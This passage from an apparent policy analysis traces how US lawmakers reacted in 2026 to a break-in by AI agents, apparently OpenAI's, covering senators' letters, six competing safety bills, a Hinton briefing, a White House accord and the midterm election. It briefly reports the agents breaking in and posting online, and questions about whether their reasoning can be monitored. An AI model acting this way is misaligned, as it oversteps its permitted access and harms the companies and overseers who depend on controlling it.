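Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited newer evidence in a letter to Altman the same day (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how the company had missed the posts and whether it had limited what METR could see. He also asked whether technical changes in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, would make agents' reasoning harder to monitor. Whoever wrote that last question understood the subject fairly well or had good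 advice.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to safety information, according to the Associated Press article *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Within a week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Both senators already supported the bill, so they probably meant their colleagues' doubts rather than their own.

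### Was it the incident or the experts?

Congress reacted much more strongly in September than in July, but the break-in may not be the only reason. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Hawley wrote to OpenAI 50 days after its disclosure, 14 days after METR's report and one day after Coxon's announcement. He could hardly have prepared 16 detailed questions in a day, so he was probably already planning the investigation when Coxon resigned, and he probably added the extinction warning late. Congress's usual August break may explain part of the delay.

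There is stronger evidence that the warnings influenced another group of senators. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse cites a Semafor report in which people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. If they were right, an expert's warning did more than the incident to influence the senators with the most power to pass a law.

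The report relied on unnamed sources, who may have had their own reasons for describing the talks as they did. Coxon's warning might have had much less effect if AI agents hadn't just broken into a company. His resignation was also more like a story than the 2023 statement on extinction was, because it centered on a person who gave something up.

Senator Bernie Sanders brought the two kinds of evidence together in a closed briefing on 16 September. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that the planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton, when asked how long lawmakers had to act, answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." It also reports that he called the break-in a "little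 Chernobyl". The analogy conveys a warning of worse to come, but unlike the Chernobyl accident, the break-in killed no one.

After the meeting, Lieu said that people should control AI and not the other way round, and Sanders said he saw a growing sense of urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Both men were already persuaded, since Sanders had called the meeting, and Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. Only one Republican senator attended, according to Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

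### Many proposals and no majority

By September, Congress had at least six proposals for making AI safer. One came from Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
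| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the government order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Replace new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal ones |
| Unpublished Senate bill | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | Set "commonsense guardrails", in Klobuchar's words |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner and two others (Democrats) | Strengthen federal oversight |
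| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a regulator sets rules |

In Kingdon's theory, policy change requires a proposal that enough people will support, which can be harder to find when six proposals are competing. The break-in didn't settle which proposal was best, because people who disagree about what caused it will want different laws.

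Little time remained for any of the six. Members of the House left in mid-September to campaign for the 3 November elections, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for acting before the vote "essentially shut". Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". By 29 September, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no "bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that he was frustrated.

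Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate found time for another problem linked to AI. One of its last votes before the election was on a bill about the effect of data centres on household electricity bills, which the House had passed 417 to 3. The bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Its Republican sponsor was in a close race, and his opponent's advertisements called him the "face of data centers". Senators could expect voters to ask about electricity bills, but probably not about a message board for AI agents.

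Solender notes that Congress has often cooperated across party lines after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws passed after the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2021 attack on the Capitol. These laws show that Congress can pass major legislation in unsettled times, but they are weak evidence that incidents lead to laws addressing their causes, since an infrastructure law does little to prevent another attack on the Capitol.

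### Who could act without Congress

President Trump denied that AI needed urgent regulation. On 14 September, he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". His reasons were mostly economic, including the claim that China would do nothing to slow AI down. On 29 September, he hosted technology leaders at the White House, where they signed an accord on policing themselves. In ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Johnson calls the accord's commitments "voluntary", and Trump says the accord is "morally" binding.

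Trump may have become more worried in those two weeks, but the accord doesn't show that he did, because a president who opposes regulation also has good reason to welcome a voluntary agreement. It lets him respond to public concern without a law.

Trump also reached an agreement with China. After he met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on "super intelligence". Beijing described the talks simply as an AI dialogue. The channel covers events like the July break-in, but the summit also dealt with trade, so the break-in may have been only a small part of the reason for the agreement.

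Only a few people had to approve the accord, the agreement with China and the FTC's subpoenas, as was true of the Brazilian mayors' tax letters. The bills needed majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

### After the election

The election changed the politics more than the incidents had. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about AI safety. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres on the same day, which suggests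 that many were thinking about data centres.

The new Democratic majority can't pass a safety law alone. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

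Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI risk. Cruz said in November that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Moran is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, which began with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to find out why and inform Congress. That could give members of Congress an early source of information other than the company responsible.

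Lau and colleagues report that Trahan, by contrast, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan and Obernolte also disagree about whether states may keep stricter rules. More evidence about AI agents won't settle that, because the question is mainly who should have the power to make the rules. The same is true of proposals for a special committee on AI. Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic chairs were also lobbying to protect their committees' powers.

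Governments can move much faster when bills and political support are already in place, as a November scandal at the chip company Nvidia shows. One of its customers was accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The Commerce Department closed a loophole in its export rules on 16 November and put the customer on its list of restricted companies a week later. Several bills on chip exports were ready, Congress had an annual defence bill to attach them to, and the House leaders of both parties supported doing so. Congress also had AI safety bills, but it had not agreed on a version, and the bills lacked the same support from party leaders. The comparison is rough, because officials had argued about chip exports for years and many of them see China as a rival. Congress had also not finished the defence bill by 1 December.

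### How far the incidents got

Of the five steps of uptake, the break-in most clearly affected attention. Members wrote letters, opened an investigation and demanded answers, several within weeks. Hawley's and Blumenthal's letters also show understanding, at least among their staff, because both describe the limits of METR's investigation, which a reader of headlines could easily have missed.

It is much harder to judge whether the incidents changed lawmakers' minds, because nobody appears to have measured what the same people thought before and after July. Many of the most outspoken figures had already taken a position, so their statements can't show that the break-in persuaded them. Cruz and Thune are more plausible examples of people it persuaded, since they lead a party whose president dismissed the danger, but Coxon's resignation reportedly prompted their talks.

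More lawmakers took public positions, and some introduced bills or opened an inquiry. None of the six federal proposals had become law by 1 December, and Lieu's bill was still in the committee that received it in July. He wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. If a federal safety law passes in 2027, it may be hard to tell how much the break-in, the researchers' warnings and the election each contributed.
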